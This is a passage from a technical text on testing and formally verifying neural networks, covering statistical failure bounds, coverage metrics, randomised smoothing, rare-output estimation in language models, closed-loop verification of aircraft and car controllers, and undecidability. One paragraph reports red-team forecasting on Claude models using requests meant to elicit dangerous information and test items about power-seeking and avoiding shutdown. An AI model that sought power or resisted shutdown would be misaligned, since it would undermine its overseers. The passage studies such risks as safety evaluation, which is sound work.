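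The 95% confidence level describes the method, not the particular network. If the true failure rate is 3/n or higher, n tests will all pass at most one time in twenty. The probability that this network has a failure rate below 3/n also depends on how reliable it could be expected to be before testing.

The formula does not include the number of units, so a network of 300 units and a language model with a trillion parameters need the same number of tests to establish the same limit on the failure rate. The computation a verifier needs can grow exponentially with the number of units. However, a network that passes every test could still have a failure rate above zero, whereas a proof rules out every violation in its domain.

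If all 1.5 million simulated encounters in the ACAS Xu certification work had passed without a failure, and the simulator produced each kind of encounter as often as it occurs in real airspace, the failure rate would be below two in a million encounters.

### A billion hours

Aviation safety requirements are far stricter than that. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, give the traditional requirement as a failure probability between 10^(−7) and 10^(−9) for a mission of one to ten hours. Software doesn't wear out, and a given program handles a given input either correctly or incorrectly, but failures still occur at random times because the program's surroundings supply inputs unpredictably.

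If failures occur at an average rate of λ per hour, the probability of none in T hours is e^(−λT). Setting this to 0.05 gives λ ≈ 3/T. To show that a system fails less than once in 10^9 hours, engineers would therefore need about 3 billion hours without a failure, or 340,000 years. Ten thousand copies running continuously would take 34 years.

Butler and Finelli give an even stricter example, a failure probability of 10^(−9) over a ten-hour mission. That means one failure in about 10^10 hours, so ten thousand copies running at once would take an average of 114 years to produce the first failure.

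Faster testing helps if a system receives few inputs in use. At a tenth of a second per test, a system that receives one input a day would take about 1.3 years to test to this standard. A system that receives ten inputs a second, such as a flight controller or a car, would take more than a million years. Engineers can run simulations on thousands of processors, but the result then applies only to the simulated world.

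Testers also cannot reach the target failure rate by repairing each fault as it appears. Butler and Finelli used data from a program whose failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would need 23 repairs, and finding the last fault alone would take about 340,000 years. Each repair also produces a new program, so testers must start counting failure-free tests again, as they must after retraining a network.

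Another proposal was to have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the output that most versions agree on. If each version fails on one input in a million, and they fail independently, two or more fail together on about three inputs in a trillion. But if all three fail on the same inputs, voting is no better than using a single version. In an experiment that Butler and Finelli describe, John Knight and Nancy Leveson gave a million inputs to 27 versions of one program and found far more simultaneous failures than independence would allow. Training networks on the same photographs is an obvious reason for them to fail together. The failure rate of a whole system therefore can't be calculated from the failure rates of its parts alone.

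Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, likewise concludes that the levels anyone can justify scientifically are "relatively modest".

### When the bound applies

The 3/n bound requires independent tests, drawn from the conditions of use, on a system that doesn't change.

Ten thousand frames from a car's camera may come from less than six minutes of driving. They show the same street in the same weather, and if the network misses a pedestrian in one frame, it will probably miss the same person in the next. The number of separate journeys is therefore a more accurate value for the sample size, n.

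The mix of conditions can matter more than the number of tests. Suppose a car's pedestrian detector never fails by day and fails on 5% of images at night. If 2% of the test images were taken at night, the measured failure rate will be about 0.1%. If the car does 20% of its driving at night, the real rate is 1%. Running more tests with the same mix would make the estimate more precise but would not move it closer to 1%.

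Developers who use the tests to choose between versions of a system can pick one that passed by luck. If they try 20 networks that all have a failure rate of 3/n, on average one will pass all n tests. They need fresh tests for the network they choose.

Testers also have to recognise a failure when they see one. This is easy when the network labels handwritten digits, but harder when a chatbot gives medical advice and nobody has written down what a good answer must contain. Butler and Finelli point out that judging an answer often takes much longer than producing it.

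Finally, a failure rate of one in a billion on randomly drawn inputs offers little protection against an attacker who can use a gradient search to find a failing input in a few seconds.

### Counting the units that tests activate

Because random testing requires so many tests, researchers have looked for ways to tell whether a smaller set is thorough. Counting the lines of code that the tests run doesn't help with a network, so *DeepXplore* (Pei et al., 2017) proposed counting the units that the tests activate.

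Neuron coverage is the share of a network's units whose output exceeds a chosen threshold in at least one test. Testers first scale the outputs in each layer to between 0 and 1 so that units are comparable. DeepXplore alters images to raise this coverage and to find cases where several similarly trained networks disagree. At least one of the networks must then be wrong, so nobody has to label the image first.

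The measure distinguishes between sets of tests. All 10,000 images in a standard test set of handwritten digits reached coverage of only 57.7%, 76.4% and 83.6% on three networks. Faults could remain in the units that no image activated.

A version of the distance network with a faulty second unit shows why activating every unit isn't enough:

ReLU(x1 − x2) + ReLU(x2 − 1.5·x1 + 0.1)

The network returns the correct distance, 0.5, for both (0.7, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.7). Each input turns on a different one of the two units, so these two passing tests achieve full coverage. But the network returns 0 for readings of 0.8 and 1, which differ by 0.2, so a temperature alarm that relied on it would stay silent.

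Coverage also does not measure which combinations of units have been tested. In the network whose units compute ReLU(xi − 0.5), a single input with every value above 0.5 turns on all n units. That test covers every unit but only one of the 2^n on/off patterns.

Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, tested whether higher coverage makes tests better. To vary coverage, they took two standard attacks, which make small changes to an image to cause an error, and added a term that rewards activating more units. They generated 2,095 test sets with more than 200,000 images for eight networks, the largest of which had 563,210 units, and calculated how coverage correlated with three qualities of a test set.

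| Quality of the test set | Strong positive correlation with coverage | Negative correlation with coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Causes many errors | 2 of 64 results | 33 of 64 |
| Contains natural-looking images | 1 of 64 | 44 of 64 |
| Leads to a balanced mix of output classes | 3 of 64 | 21 of 64 |

An engineer who tried to raise coverage would therefore often have produced stranger images that exposed fewer errors. Harel-Canada and colleagues warn that these findings are correlations, and they do not call the measure useless. They counted errors caused by deliberate attacks, so the results may differ for faults that appear in ordinary use.

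Earlier successes probably came from the search for adversarial inputs that accompanied the coverage measure, as *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) argues. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2022) cites work by Yan and colleagues in which a coverage-driven method was less effective at finding defects than a gradient-based one.

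Later measures take account of how units vary together. One of them, Neural Coverage (NLC), adds up the variances and covariances of the outputs in each layer. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) show in *Revisiting “Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing”* that adding tests can lower its value. If two tests give a unit activations of 10 and −10, the variance is 100. Adding tests with activations of 5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5, even though the larger set includes both original tests.

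To keep the score from falling, NLC's designers ignore any test that would lower it, but the final score then depends on the order of the tests. It is 62.5 if the tests with activations of 5 and −5 run first, and 100 if they run last. In experiments on real networks, Kim and colleagues found that the order could lower the score by up to 10.42%. NLC also has no maximum, so a tester can't use it to decide when to stop.

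Activating every part of a network is therefore a poor substitute for checking what the network does. Measuring variety among the inputs looks more promising. Kim and colleagues mention a method that maps each input to a small set of learned features and counts the combinations of features that the tests include, without using the network's units. Its scores correlated strongly with the number of faults found.

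### Randomised smoothing

Statistical tests can also support a proof about nearby inputs. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019), Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter build a classifier g from any classifier f. To classify an input x, g makes many copies of x, adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to every number in each copy, runs f on the noisy copies, and returns the class that f gives most often.

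Suppose f returns class A for at least a fraction pA of all possible noisy copies, and pA is more than a half. Then g returns A for every input within a distance

R = σ · Φ^(−1)(pA)

of x. Here Φ^(−1)(pA) is the point, measured in standard deviations from the mean, below which a normally distributed number falls with probability pA. It is 0 for pA = 0.5 and about 1.28 for pA = 0.9. The distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the input's numbers, unlike the largest single change used in the verification of local robustness.

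In the worst case, f divides the space around x with a flat boundary between class A and everything else. Since a fraction pA of the noisy copies land on A's side, the boundary must be σ · Φ^(−1)(pA) away from x. If someone moves x towards the boundary by less than this distance, more than half of the noisy copies still land on A's side, so A still wins the vote. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter prove that no other division with the same pA loses votes for A faster as x moves. The proof doesn't depend on f's units, so it applies to a network of any size or design.

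Engineers can estimate pA by sampling, although its exact value is unknown. If f returns A for all n noisy copies, the 3/n bound gives pA ≥ 1 − 3/n with 95% confidence. The bound's assumptions are easy to satisfy here because the engineers generate the noise themselves. For σ = 0.25, the radius is as follows.

| Noisy copies, all classified as A | Lower limit on pA | Radius R |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0.99 | 0.58 |
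| 3,000 | 0.999 | 0.77 |
| 30,000 | 0.9999 | 0.93 |
| 300,000 | 0.99999 | 1.07 |

A thousand times as much work therefore less than doubles the radius. For a photograph with 150,528 colour values between 0 and 1, a radius of 0.77 allows a change of 0.77 to a single value, or of about 0.002 to every value at once, which is half a brightness step on a 256-level scale.

More noise increases σ but also obscures the picture, so pA falls. If f gives the wrong class for one noisy copy in ten, R can't exceed 0.32 at σ = 0.25, however many copies the engineers test. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the 2019 method classified 49% of test images correctly with a certified radius of at least 0.5.

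The guarantee covers g, not f. Suppose f misclassifies x and a tiny region around it but is right everywhere else nearby. The noisy copies of x almost never land in that region, so g classifies x correctly with a large certified radius, even though f gets x wrong. A manufacturer that certifies g but installs f to save time therefore has no guarantee for the classifier it installed.

Running g in a deployed system takes a lot of computation. A car that used 3,000 noisy copies of each frame, at 30 frames a second, would have to run the network 90,000 times a second. It could use fewer copies to find the winning class, but would be more likely to pick the wrong one. At 95% confidence, up to one certificate in twenty could overstate its radius, which is why the 2019 experiments used 99.9%.

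### Rare outputs of language models

Companies that run language models need to know about very rare failures because people use the models so much. At a billion requests a day, an output with a probability of one in a billion appears about once a day. To show that an output is rarer than one in a billion, ordinary testing would need 3 billion requests that never produce it. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to estimate such probabilities from far fewer requests.

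Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, compared methods for estimating how often a model would choose a particular next token (a word or piece of a word), in a setting where they could check the answers. They used transformers with one, two and four layers, and eight kinds of random text. They ran each model on 2^32 samples, about 4.3 billion, to find the true frequencies, and selected tokens with probabilities between 10^(−9) and 10^(−5). Each estimation method could run the model only 2^16 times, or 65,536, which is too few for ordinary testing to show that a probability is lower than about one in 22,000.

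Importance sampling draws inputs that favour the rare output more often than they occur in ordinary text, then corrects for this by weighting the results. If ordinary text contains an input x with probability p(x) and the sampler picks it with probability q(x), each success counts as p(x)/q(x). Suppose an output appears always and only after a word with probability one in a million, and the sampler picks that word half the time. Each success then counts as two in a million, and half of the samples succeed, so the average is the correct one in a million. A few dozen samples are enough to estimate this rate.

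The sampler must find inputs that produce the output, which is infeasible for some functions. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash. Nobody can find an input with a given hash, but the probability of that hash is easy to estimate by treating the hash as random. They therefore also tried to estimate the probability of rare outputs from the network's internal values.

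Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD) records the activations just before the output for a set of inputs. It splits each record into a component that favours the rare output and a remainder, then combines every component with every remainder. From 65,536 inputs, it gets about 4.3 billion artificial records and counts how many would produce the rare output.

This recombination assumes that the two pieces are independent. In the distance network, recombining the two units' outputs this way would give sums of up to 2, though the network never returns more than 1. QLD avoids the simplest of these errors by choosing uncorrelated pieces, but these can still depend on each other.

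Importance sampling gave the best estimates in Wu and Hilton's tests, followed by QLD, and both beat ordinary sampling. The setting was narrow, since the tokens of each input were independent of each other and the behaviour was the output of a single token. A developer could block a dangerous token. The failures that matter are more likely to involve long answers or a series of actions.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) identifies a weakness in how Wu and Hilton scored these methods. Importance sampling often finds no successful input for the rarest tokens, so it returns an estimate of zero, and the score is undefined at zero. Wu and Hilton adjusted the estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which would be unknown in practice.

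Parulekar and Liu introduced a score that also works for estimates of zero, and a method that estimates the probability of a rare output in stages. The method keeps a population of internal activations, discards those furthest from producing the output, and replaces them with variations of the rest. The estimate is the product of the fractions that survive each stage. Nine stages with a survival rate of one in ten would give 10^(−9), and each stage needs only a moderate number of samples.

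When the score penalized overestimates and underestimates equally, the staged method did better than QLD on the one-layer and four-layer models and about as well on the two-layer model. QLD could do better when underestimates were penalized more heavily, because it tends to overestimate. Someone checking for catastrophic failures may reasonably prefer that bias.

For larger models, *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) extrapolates from a small test to a large deployment. It measures the probability that each request produces the bad behaviour, rather than only recording whether the model misbehaved in a single answer. This probability can be informative even if no bad answer has appeared.

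Jones and colleagues found that the highest of these probabilities grows predictably with the number of requests. If Q(n) is the level that one request in n exceeds, −ln Q(n) shrinks by roughly the same factor each time n grows tenfold. Suppose Q is 0.0001 for a hundred requests and 0.001 for a thousand. Then −ln Q falls by a quarter, from 9.2 to 6.9. Two more tenfold increases would reduce it to 3.9, so the highest probability among 100,000 requests is forecast to be about 2%. In practice, they fit the trend to the ten highest probabilities in the test.

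The method was tested on Claude models from 2024, with requests designed to obtain dangerous information. When 900 requests were used to forecast the worst result among 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value in 86% of cases. Across all settings tested, 72% of forecasts were this close, and 34% underestimated the risk. In a separate test, the model answered multiple-choice questions about topics such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown, under up to 100,000 different sets of instructions. Forecasts of its highest probability of choosing the bad answer were off by 0.05 on average.

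A forecast that may be off by a factor of ten either way can still give a developer reason to investigate before release. The method assumes that future requests will resemble those in the test. That assumption fails if attackers adapt to the model or users find new uses for it. The experiments covered at most a thousandfold increase in scale, whereas going from a thousand requests to a billion is a millionfold increase.

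Newer work focuses on long answers, in which signs of a rare failure may appear early. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) repeatedly shift sampling towards partial answers that look more likely to end in the failure. They estimate this likelihood from the model's internal activations, without training a second model. They report that this is more efficient than ordinary sampling on both small and large models.

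A perfect guide for such a search would give the exact probability of failure after each partial answer. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) points out that this probability, before the first word, is the number researchers want to estimate. Practical methods must use a rough guide, which is hard to train because a failure with probability μ appears only about once in 1/μ ordinary runs.

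### Waymo's record on the road

Waymo's driverless cars have one of the largest test records of any system that relies on neural networks. The company analysed more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026. Waymo found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, as Fortune reported in November 2026.

This is strong evidence about a common kind of harm in the conditions where the cars have driven. It covers the whole car that passengers rely on, including its sensors, maps and ordinary software. However, the company did the analysis itself, and the result depends on how well it matched human drivers to the same roads. The software also changed while the cars drove these miles, so the figure is an average over several versions.

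Deaths are harder to compare. Human drivers in the United States have a little over one fatal crash per 100 million miles, so they would have about three in 270 million. With expected numbers that small, chance has a large effect on the comparison.

On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's self-driving cars from freeways, calling the operations "an imminent hazard to public safety". According to Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, the cars had repeatedly driven into active construction zones, and a widely shared video showed one trying to pass police who were holding back traffic. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) reported that Waymo then stopped freeway rides across the country, which it had offered in five of its 13 operating areas. It was the company's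 second freeway pause of the year. California's restriction lasts until Waymo corrects the problems, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*.

The crash record is consistent with the ban. Waymo says the incidents caused no collisions or injuries, so they did not add to the injury crash count. Even if one had caused an injury, it would barely have changed an average over 270 million miles.

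The record also contains much less evidence about rare situations. Suppose one mile in 100,000 passes through a freeway construction zone. Then 270 million miles include only 2,700 such miles. Even if the cars had driven all of them without a mistake, the 3/n bound would only put their mistake rate below about one per 900 miles of construction zone. To learn more, engineers have to test construction zones separately and in large numbers, so someone must first list them as a condition worth testing.

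### The draft standard on statistical methods

ISO (2025) has drafted a standard for this kind of testing, ISO/IEC 24029-3, to accompany its 2023 standard on mathematical proof. The draft describes statistical methods as "not sound", because they can miss violations, but useful for exploring a wide range of inputs and finding counterexamples.

Developers would have to describe the intended domain and the disturbances the network should withstand, such as poor lighting or background noise. They would then test each disturbance separately where possible, and in meaningful combinations. The test data must represent the conditions of use and, as far as practicable, be independent in content from the training data. Developers must also justify the pass mark and set it before the assessment, so that nobody can lower it after seeing the results.

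After a network's release, the draft requires the operator to regularly collect new data from use and check the network against the original pass marks. If the network continues to learn, the operator must test it on both old and new data. The draft also recommends retesting when someone moves a network to different hardware or changes its arithmetic.

The draft allows developers to compare networks using measures based on the curvature of their outputs, but not to treat these measures as proof that any one network is robust. It also states that when a network's outputs affect its later inputs, tests can miss the sequences that lead to a dangerous state, and that the probability of missing them is hard to estimate.

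The draft sets no numerical pass marks, which is reasonable because a film recommender and a car need different ones. A more serious gap is that its rule for targeted tests compares the pass mark with the measured failure rate without requiring a confidence limit. If the pass mark is 1%, a network that passes all 100 tests has a measured failure rate of zero and meets the rule. The 3/n bound shows only that its true failure rate is below about 3%. Supporting the claim of 1% would take about 300 tests with no failures.

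National standards bodies finished voting on the draft by 28 April 2026, and ISO's catalogue still listed it as under development in June. The draft's requirements may change until ISO publishes a final version, and until then a developer can't claim to conform to it as an International Standard.

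## Verifying a network that acts repeatedly

A collision-avoidance network affects its own later inputs, unlike a pedestrian detector that labels separate photographs. The network's advice turns the aircraft, which changes the distances and angles that reach the network a second later. Engineers call the controlled system the plant, and the network and plant together a closed loop. A proof about one output covers only one second of a flight that may need hundreds of decisions.

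A loop's reachable set is the set of states it can enter from given starting states. The loop is safe if this set contains no unsafe state. Verifiers can rarely calculate the set exactly, so they calculate a larger set that contains it, and the excess can grow with every step.

### How the error grows from step to step

Suppose x is a cart's distance from its mark on a track, starting between −1 and 1. A network with two ReLU units reads x and returns a movement u:

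u = −0.5·ReLU(x) + 0.5·ReLU(−x)

x′ = x + u

Only the first unit is on when x is positive, and only the second is on when x is negative. In both cases u = −0.5x, so the distance from x to zero halves at each step, and after ten steps x lies within about ±0.001.

An interval calculation gives a very different result. If x is in [−r, r], then

ReLU(x) is in [0, r] and ReLU(−x) is in [0, r]

u is in [−0.5r, 0.5r]

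x′ is in [−1.5r, 1.5r]

The bound grows by half at each step and reaches about ±58 after ten, so it is sound but too loose to be useful. The calculation discards the fact that u always points back towards the mark, so it includes the case where a cart at x = 1 moves a further 0.5 away.

Linear bounds keep part of this relationship. ReLU(x) lies between x/2 and x/2 + r/2, and ReLU(−x) lies between −x/2 and −x/2 + r/2. Therefore u is within r/4 of −x/2, and x′ is within r/4 of x/2. This keeps x′ within [−0.75r, 0.75r], so the bound now shrinks. If the verifier also splits the set at x = 0, each unit is either on or off throughout each half, and the calculation becomes exact.

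| Method | Bound on x after ten steps |
|---|---|
| Intervals | ±58 |
| Intervals, split at 0 before each step | ±1 |
| Linear bounds | ±0.056 |
| Linear bounds, split at 0 before each step | ±0.001 |

With more than one variable, a plant alone can cause the same trouble. If each step rotates a square of states by 45 degrees, the smallest upright box around the rotated square is 1.41 times as wide as the original. A verifier that draws a new box after every step has a box 32 times too wide after ten steps, although the true set has rotated without growing.

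Better representations turn with the set. One is the star set, which Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues (2026), in *NNV3*, define as all points

x = c + α1·v1 + … + αm·vm

whose coefficients α1 to αm satisfy a list of linear inequalities. Zonotopes, which some single-pass verifiers also use, are a special case. A linear step changes the centre c and the directions v1 to vm but leaves the inequalities alone, so it costs no precision. Cutting the set where a unit switches on adds one inequality.

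Most plants change continuously between the network's decisions and follow differential equations that nobody can solve exactly. Some tools handle these with Taylor models, which describe the state at each moment as a polynomial in the starting state plus a small interval that contains the error.

### Proofs with no time limit

Following a set for ten steps proves nothing about the eleventh. A proof for all time needs an invariant, which is a set S of states that the loop cannot leave. The loop is safe for ever if

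- every starting state is in S,
- the next state is in S whenever the present one is, and
- no unsafe state is in S.

Suppose the cart hits a buffer when x goes beyond ±2. The set [−1, 1] meets all three conditions. It contains the starting states and no unsafe ones, and if x is between −1 and 1, then x′ = 0.5x is between −0.5 and 0.5, which is still inside the set. The cart therefore never hits the buffer.

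The second condition concerns a single pass through the network, so an ordinary verifier can check it, and loose bounds may be enough. Linear bounds put x′ within ±0.75, which proves the condition. Even intervals with a split at 0 prove it, since they give exactly ±1.

Finding a suitable set is harder, because the obvious candidate often fails. The tutorial *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes a car two feet from a wall and travelling at 100 miles an hour. The car hasn't hit the wall, but no controller can now prevent it from doing so. "Has not hit the wall" is therefore not an invariant. If d is the distance to the wall, v the speed and b the strongest possible braking, the car can stop in time only if

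v² ≤ 2·b·d

The states that satisfy this inequality do form an invariant, provided that the controller brakes fully whenever the two sides become equal.

A barrier certificate expresses the same idea with a function B that assigns a number to each state. B must be zero or less for every starting state and positive for every unsafe state, and the loop must never carry a state where B is zero or less to one where B is positive. For the cart, B(x) = x² − 1 works, because x² falls at each step. For the car, B = v² − 2·b·d works. Under full braking both terms fall at the rate 2·b·v, so B stays constant and never becomes positive.

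For complicated plants, researchers sometimes train a second network to serve as B, and that network must be verified too. *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (2025) describes two existing methods: give the whole system to a logic or optimisation solver, or check a fine grid of states and use a limit on how fast B can change between grid points. It proposes a third, which checks the certificate during operation for a short period ahead. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) reports that nobody had verified such certificates for continuous-time plants with anything beyond simple linear controllers.

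Teuber and colleagues avoid training a certificate by reusing invariants that control engineers have already proved. They start from a control envelope, a rule that lists the permitted actions in each state without choosing among them. For cruise control, the envelope always permits full braking and permits acceleration only when there is enough room. A proof in a logic for differential equations shows that any controller that obeys the envelope stays within the invariant. The remaining question about the network is

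for every state in the invariant: the network's action is one that the envelope permits

This is again a question about one pass. It involves squares such as v², which standard verifiers can't handle, so the researchers' tool encloses the curves between straight lines and then checks any apparent violation exactly. For a cruise-control network, the tool took 47 to 300 seconds to finish a proof or list every region of violations.

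### What the tools verified in 2026

ARCH-COMP is a yearly comparison of tools that verify physical systems, with a category for systems controlled by neural networks. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes how four tools did on 12 benchmarks. No network in these benchmarks had more than a thousand units or five hidden layers. By contrast, verifiers that check only a single pass through a network have handled an image classifier with 138 million parameters.

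The benchmarks contain 23 separate questions. At least one tool proved the property in 14 of them, at least one found a violation in 7, and no tool resolved the other 2.

| System | Consecutive decisions | Best result |
|---|---|---|
| Cruise control, after the car ahead brakes | 50 | proved by all four tools |
| Simple model of a car steering to a target | 50 | proved by three tools |
| Quadrotor holding its height | 50 | proved by two tools |
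| Airplane | 20 | violation found |
| Spacecraft docking | 40 | not settled |
| Pole balanced on a cart | 500 | proved only for a smaller set of starting states |

The specification for the docking controller limits the spacecraft's speed according to its distance from the target. It is the only nonlinear specification in the competition, because speed and distance are both square roots of sums of squares. The controller looked stable in simulations, but the reachable set that the tool CORA computed for it "explodes over time". Another tool, JuliaReach, finished a proof after halving the range of starting velocities. For the balanced pole, CORA had to reduce the range of each of the four starting values to 40% of its original width, which leaves less than 3% of the original set.

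The proofs that succeeded cover little. The cruise-control proof holds for only five seconds of driving and assumes that the car's starting speed lies within a range of 0.2. Teuber and colleagues object that a cruise control has to be safe on a trip of any length.

Small changes in the assumptions reversed some answers. In VerticalCAS, a simplified system that advises pilots to climb or descend, the pilot may choose how hard to accelerate when following the advice. For one initial climb rate, the tools proved that the aircraft stays more than 100 feet above or below the intruder if the pilot always picks the middle acceleration, but found a violation if the pilot always picks the worst one. The result for a pendulum controller depended on timing. The controller violated a specification in immrax, which models the network as responding continuously, although the other three tools had proved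 that specification with the network responding at fixed intervals.

Training a network on sets of states instead of single points can make it easier to verify. CORA took 412 seconds to verify a robot's navigation network after ordinary training, but 2.3 seconds to verify a network of the same size trained on sets.

Progress on these problems has been slow. *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) reports that five tools attempted the same 12 benchmarks a year earlier. The tools that returned in 2026 settled essentially the same questions, some of them faster. For networks too large to analyse exactly, Tumlin and colleagues' tool also has a mode that samples the system's behaviour and gives a probabilistic guarantee, which is closer to testing than to proof.

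### Near mid-air collisions in ACAS Xu

Researchers have studied the ACAS Xu networks more than any other controller. These networks advise an unmanned aircraft which way to turn, and most of the work on them concerns single outputs. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) set out to show that the 45 networks prevent every near mid-air collision. In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) tried to prove this for the full range of speeds and directions, and found that the networks allow some near mid-air collisions.

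Bak and Tran made the problem as easy as they reasonably could by assuming that the sensors are perfect, the aircraft follows advice at once, and the intruder flies straight at a constant speed. A failure under these conditions therefore can't be attributed to the weather or a slow pilot. A near mid-air collision means that the aircraft are less than 500 feet apart horizontally with no vertical separation.

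Their method works backwards from the collision. It divides the unsafe states into about 1.27 million small sets, then calculates which states could have led to each set one second earlier, two seconds earlier and so on. The system is unsafe if this calculation reaches a state in which the aircraft are still out of range of each other, and safe if every set runs out of possible earlier states before that happens.

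The method rounds positions, speeds and headings to a grid before they enter the network, so the network behaves like a large lookup table. To find the network's advice at each step, the verifier only has to run it on each grid point, so the network's size and design don't matter. The resulting proof applies to the system with rounding. If the proof fails, the researchers replay the encounter where it failed on the original networks. If the encounter is harmless there, they make the grid finer and try again.

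The method found violations within a minute, and they also occurred in the original networks. In one encounter, a fast intruder approaches a slow aircraft from behind. The slow aircraft is already moving out of the intruder's path when the system turns it back into that path. In another, the advice switches from a weak left turn to a strong right turn a few seconds before the near-collision. At that moment the intruder is directly behind the aircraft, and the number representing the direction to the intruder jumps from −π to π.

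Verifiers had already proved property φ3 for every network it applies to, so none of those networks outputs "clear of conflict" when an intruder is close, dead ahead and approaching. But φ3 does not cover where a turn takes the aircraft, and the system that steered an aircraft into danger did so by advising a turn.

Simulation could easily have missed some of these encounters. Bak and Tran ran 100 batches of 1.5 million random encounters with both aircraft at the same height, and each batch contained about 17 near-collisions. When the aircraft started at different heights, the 100 batches contained 7 near-collisions in total, so at least 93 batches contained none. In earlier simulations with realistic sensor noise, the estimated probability of a near-collision was about one in 10,000, but the results couldn't show whether the noise or the networks were responsible.

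Bak and Tran proved a limited result, that the system with rounding avoids every near-collision if the aircraft flies at between 1,000 and 1,200 feet a second. The proof took 32 minutes and checked 3.7 million cases. However, it tests the separation only once a second, and two aircraft approaching head-on at these speeds can cross the 1,000-foot danger zone in half a second. Bak and Tran note that enlarging the sets to cover the time between checks would close this gap.

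Results for related systems vary with the version of the networks and the encounters considered. *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019) verified two simplified systems, VerticalCAS and HorizontalCAS. According to Bak and Tran, the HorizontalCAS analysis took 227 hours of processor time with both aircraft at fixed speeds.

Teuber and colleagues later applied their invariant method to VerticalCAS networks, for intruders in level flight. Each network has 270 ReLU units and is used after a different piece of previous advice. The researchers proved that the two networks used after "do not climb" and "do not descend" never give advice that leads to an avoidable near-collision. The six networks used after stronger advice all failed, with between 5,259 and 49,428 regions of violations each. In one example, the aircraft is climbing as instructed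 when the network's advice changes to descending, and a near-collision follows six seconds later. The analysis excludes "clear of conflict" advice, so even the two proofs are incomplete.

### What no verifier can decide

A complete verifier exists for a single pass through a ReLU network, though it may be very slow. If the network runs in a loop without a time limit, no complete verifier can exist, because a small network applied repeatedly to its own output can carry out any computation.

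Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag showed this in the early 1990s for recurrent networks with unlimited precision. Their construction has to store a computer's memory, which may be any length, in a fixed number of units. It does so by packing a whole list of bits b1, b2, b3 and so on into one number:

x = (2·b1 + 1)/4 + (2·b2 + 1)/16 + (2·b3 + 1)/64 + …

In base 4, this writes each 0 as the digit 1 and each 1 as the digit 3. The list 1, 0, 1 becomes 0.859375. Two ReLU units can then read the first bit, and a weighted sum removes it from the list:

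first bit = ReLU(4x − 2) − ReLU(4x − 3)

remaining list = 4x − 2·(first bit) − 1

For x = 0.859375, the first bit is 1 and the remaining list is 0.4375, which encodes 0, 1. The base-4 code leaves a gap between 0.5 and 0.75 in which the network's output can rise from 0 to 1. Ordinary binary wouldn't work, because the first bit jumps from 0 to 1 at one half and a ReLU network's output is continuous.

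Two such numbers can hold everything to the left and right of a position on a tape, which is enough to simulate a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. Alan Turing proved that no program can decide, for every such machine, whether it will eventually stop. A verifier that could always correctly decide whether the loop ever enters the state that means "stopped" would solve Turing's problem, so that question is undecidable.

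*The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems* (Schilling and Zimmermann, 2024) proves that reachability is undecidable even for tiny networks with three inputs, three outputs, six hidden layers and whole-number weights. The problem remains undecidable when the plant only passes the output back as the next input. The networks in the proof simulate a machine with two counters, so they need whole numbers of unlimited size instead of unlimited decimal places.

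*Iterated Narrow Networks* (Bournez, Cohen and Wurm, 2026) gives a construction with four units per layer. It also addresses an objection to the older construction, which is that verifiers start from a box of states, where almost no point is a valid code for a tape. In the new network, a fourth number becomes positive as soon as the simulation reads an invalid digit and never returns to zero, so the property being verified can exclude such runs.

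They also showed how the difficulty depends on the time limit. If the number of steps is comparable to the size of the problem, the question is NP-complete, as it is for a single pass. If the limit is written as an ordinary number, such as 1,000,000,000, a few digits can specify an enormous number of steps. The question then becomes NEXP-complete, which means it is as hard as any problem whose "yes" answers can be checked in exponential time. No polynomial-time method can solve a NEXP-complete problem, whether or not P equals NP. With no limit, the question is undecidable.

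Undecidability also means that, for any given checker, some safe loops have no invariant it can confirm. If every safe loop had such an invariant, a program could find one by trying each candidate in turn. Running the loop forward from its one starting state would eventually reach any violation. Doing both at once would therefore decide whether any given loop is safe, which is impossible.

A particular loop can still be easy to verify, as with the cart on its track, where the proof took two lines. Each step of the cart also brings neighbouring states closer together, while in the constructed networks, reading a digit from a tape pushes them four times further apart. This difference may matter. Bournez and colleagues believe that loops which never push states apart aren't subject to the worst of these results, but they haven't proved it.

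Undecidability does not arise on real computers, because their numbers have a fixed number of digits. A 64-bit floating-point number can hold about 26 bits of the tape. With finitely many states, a loop must eventually repeat one, and a verifier that runs the loop until then has covered everything that can happen from that starting state. But three 32-bit numbers have 2^96 possible combinations, and going through them at a billion steps a second could take about 200 times the age of the universe for one starting state. Bak and Tran's rounding makes this finiteness useful in practice by keeping the number of distinct inputs small.

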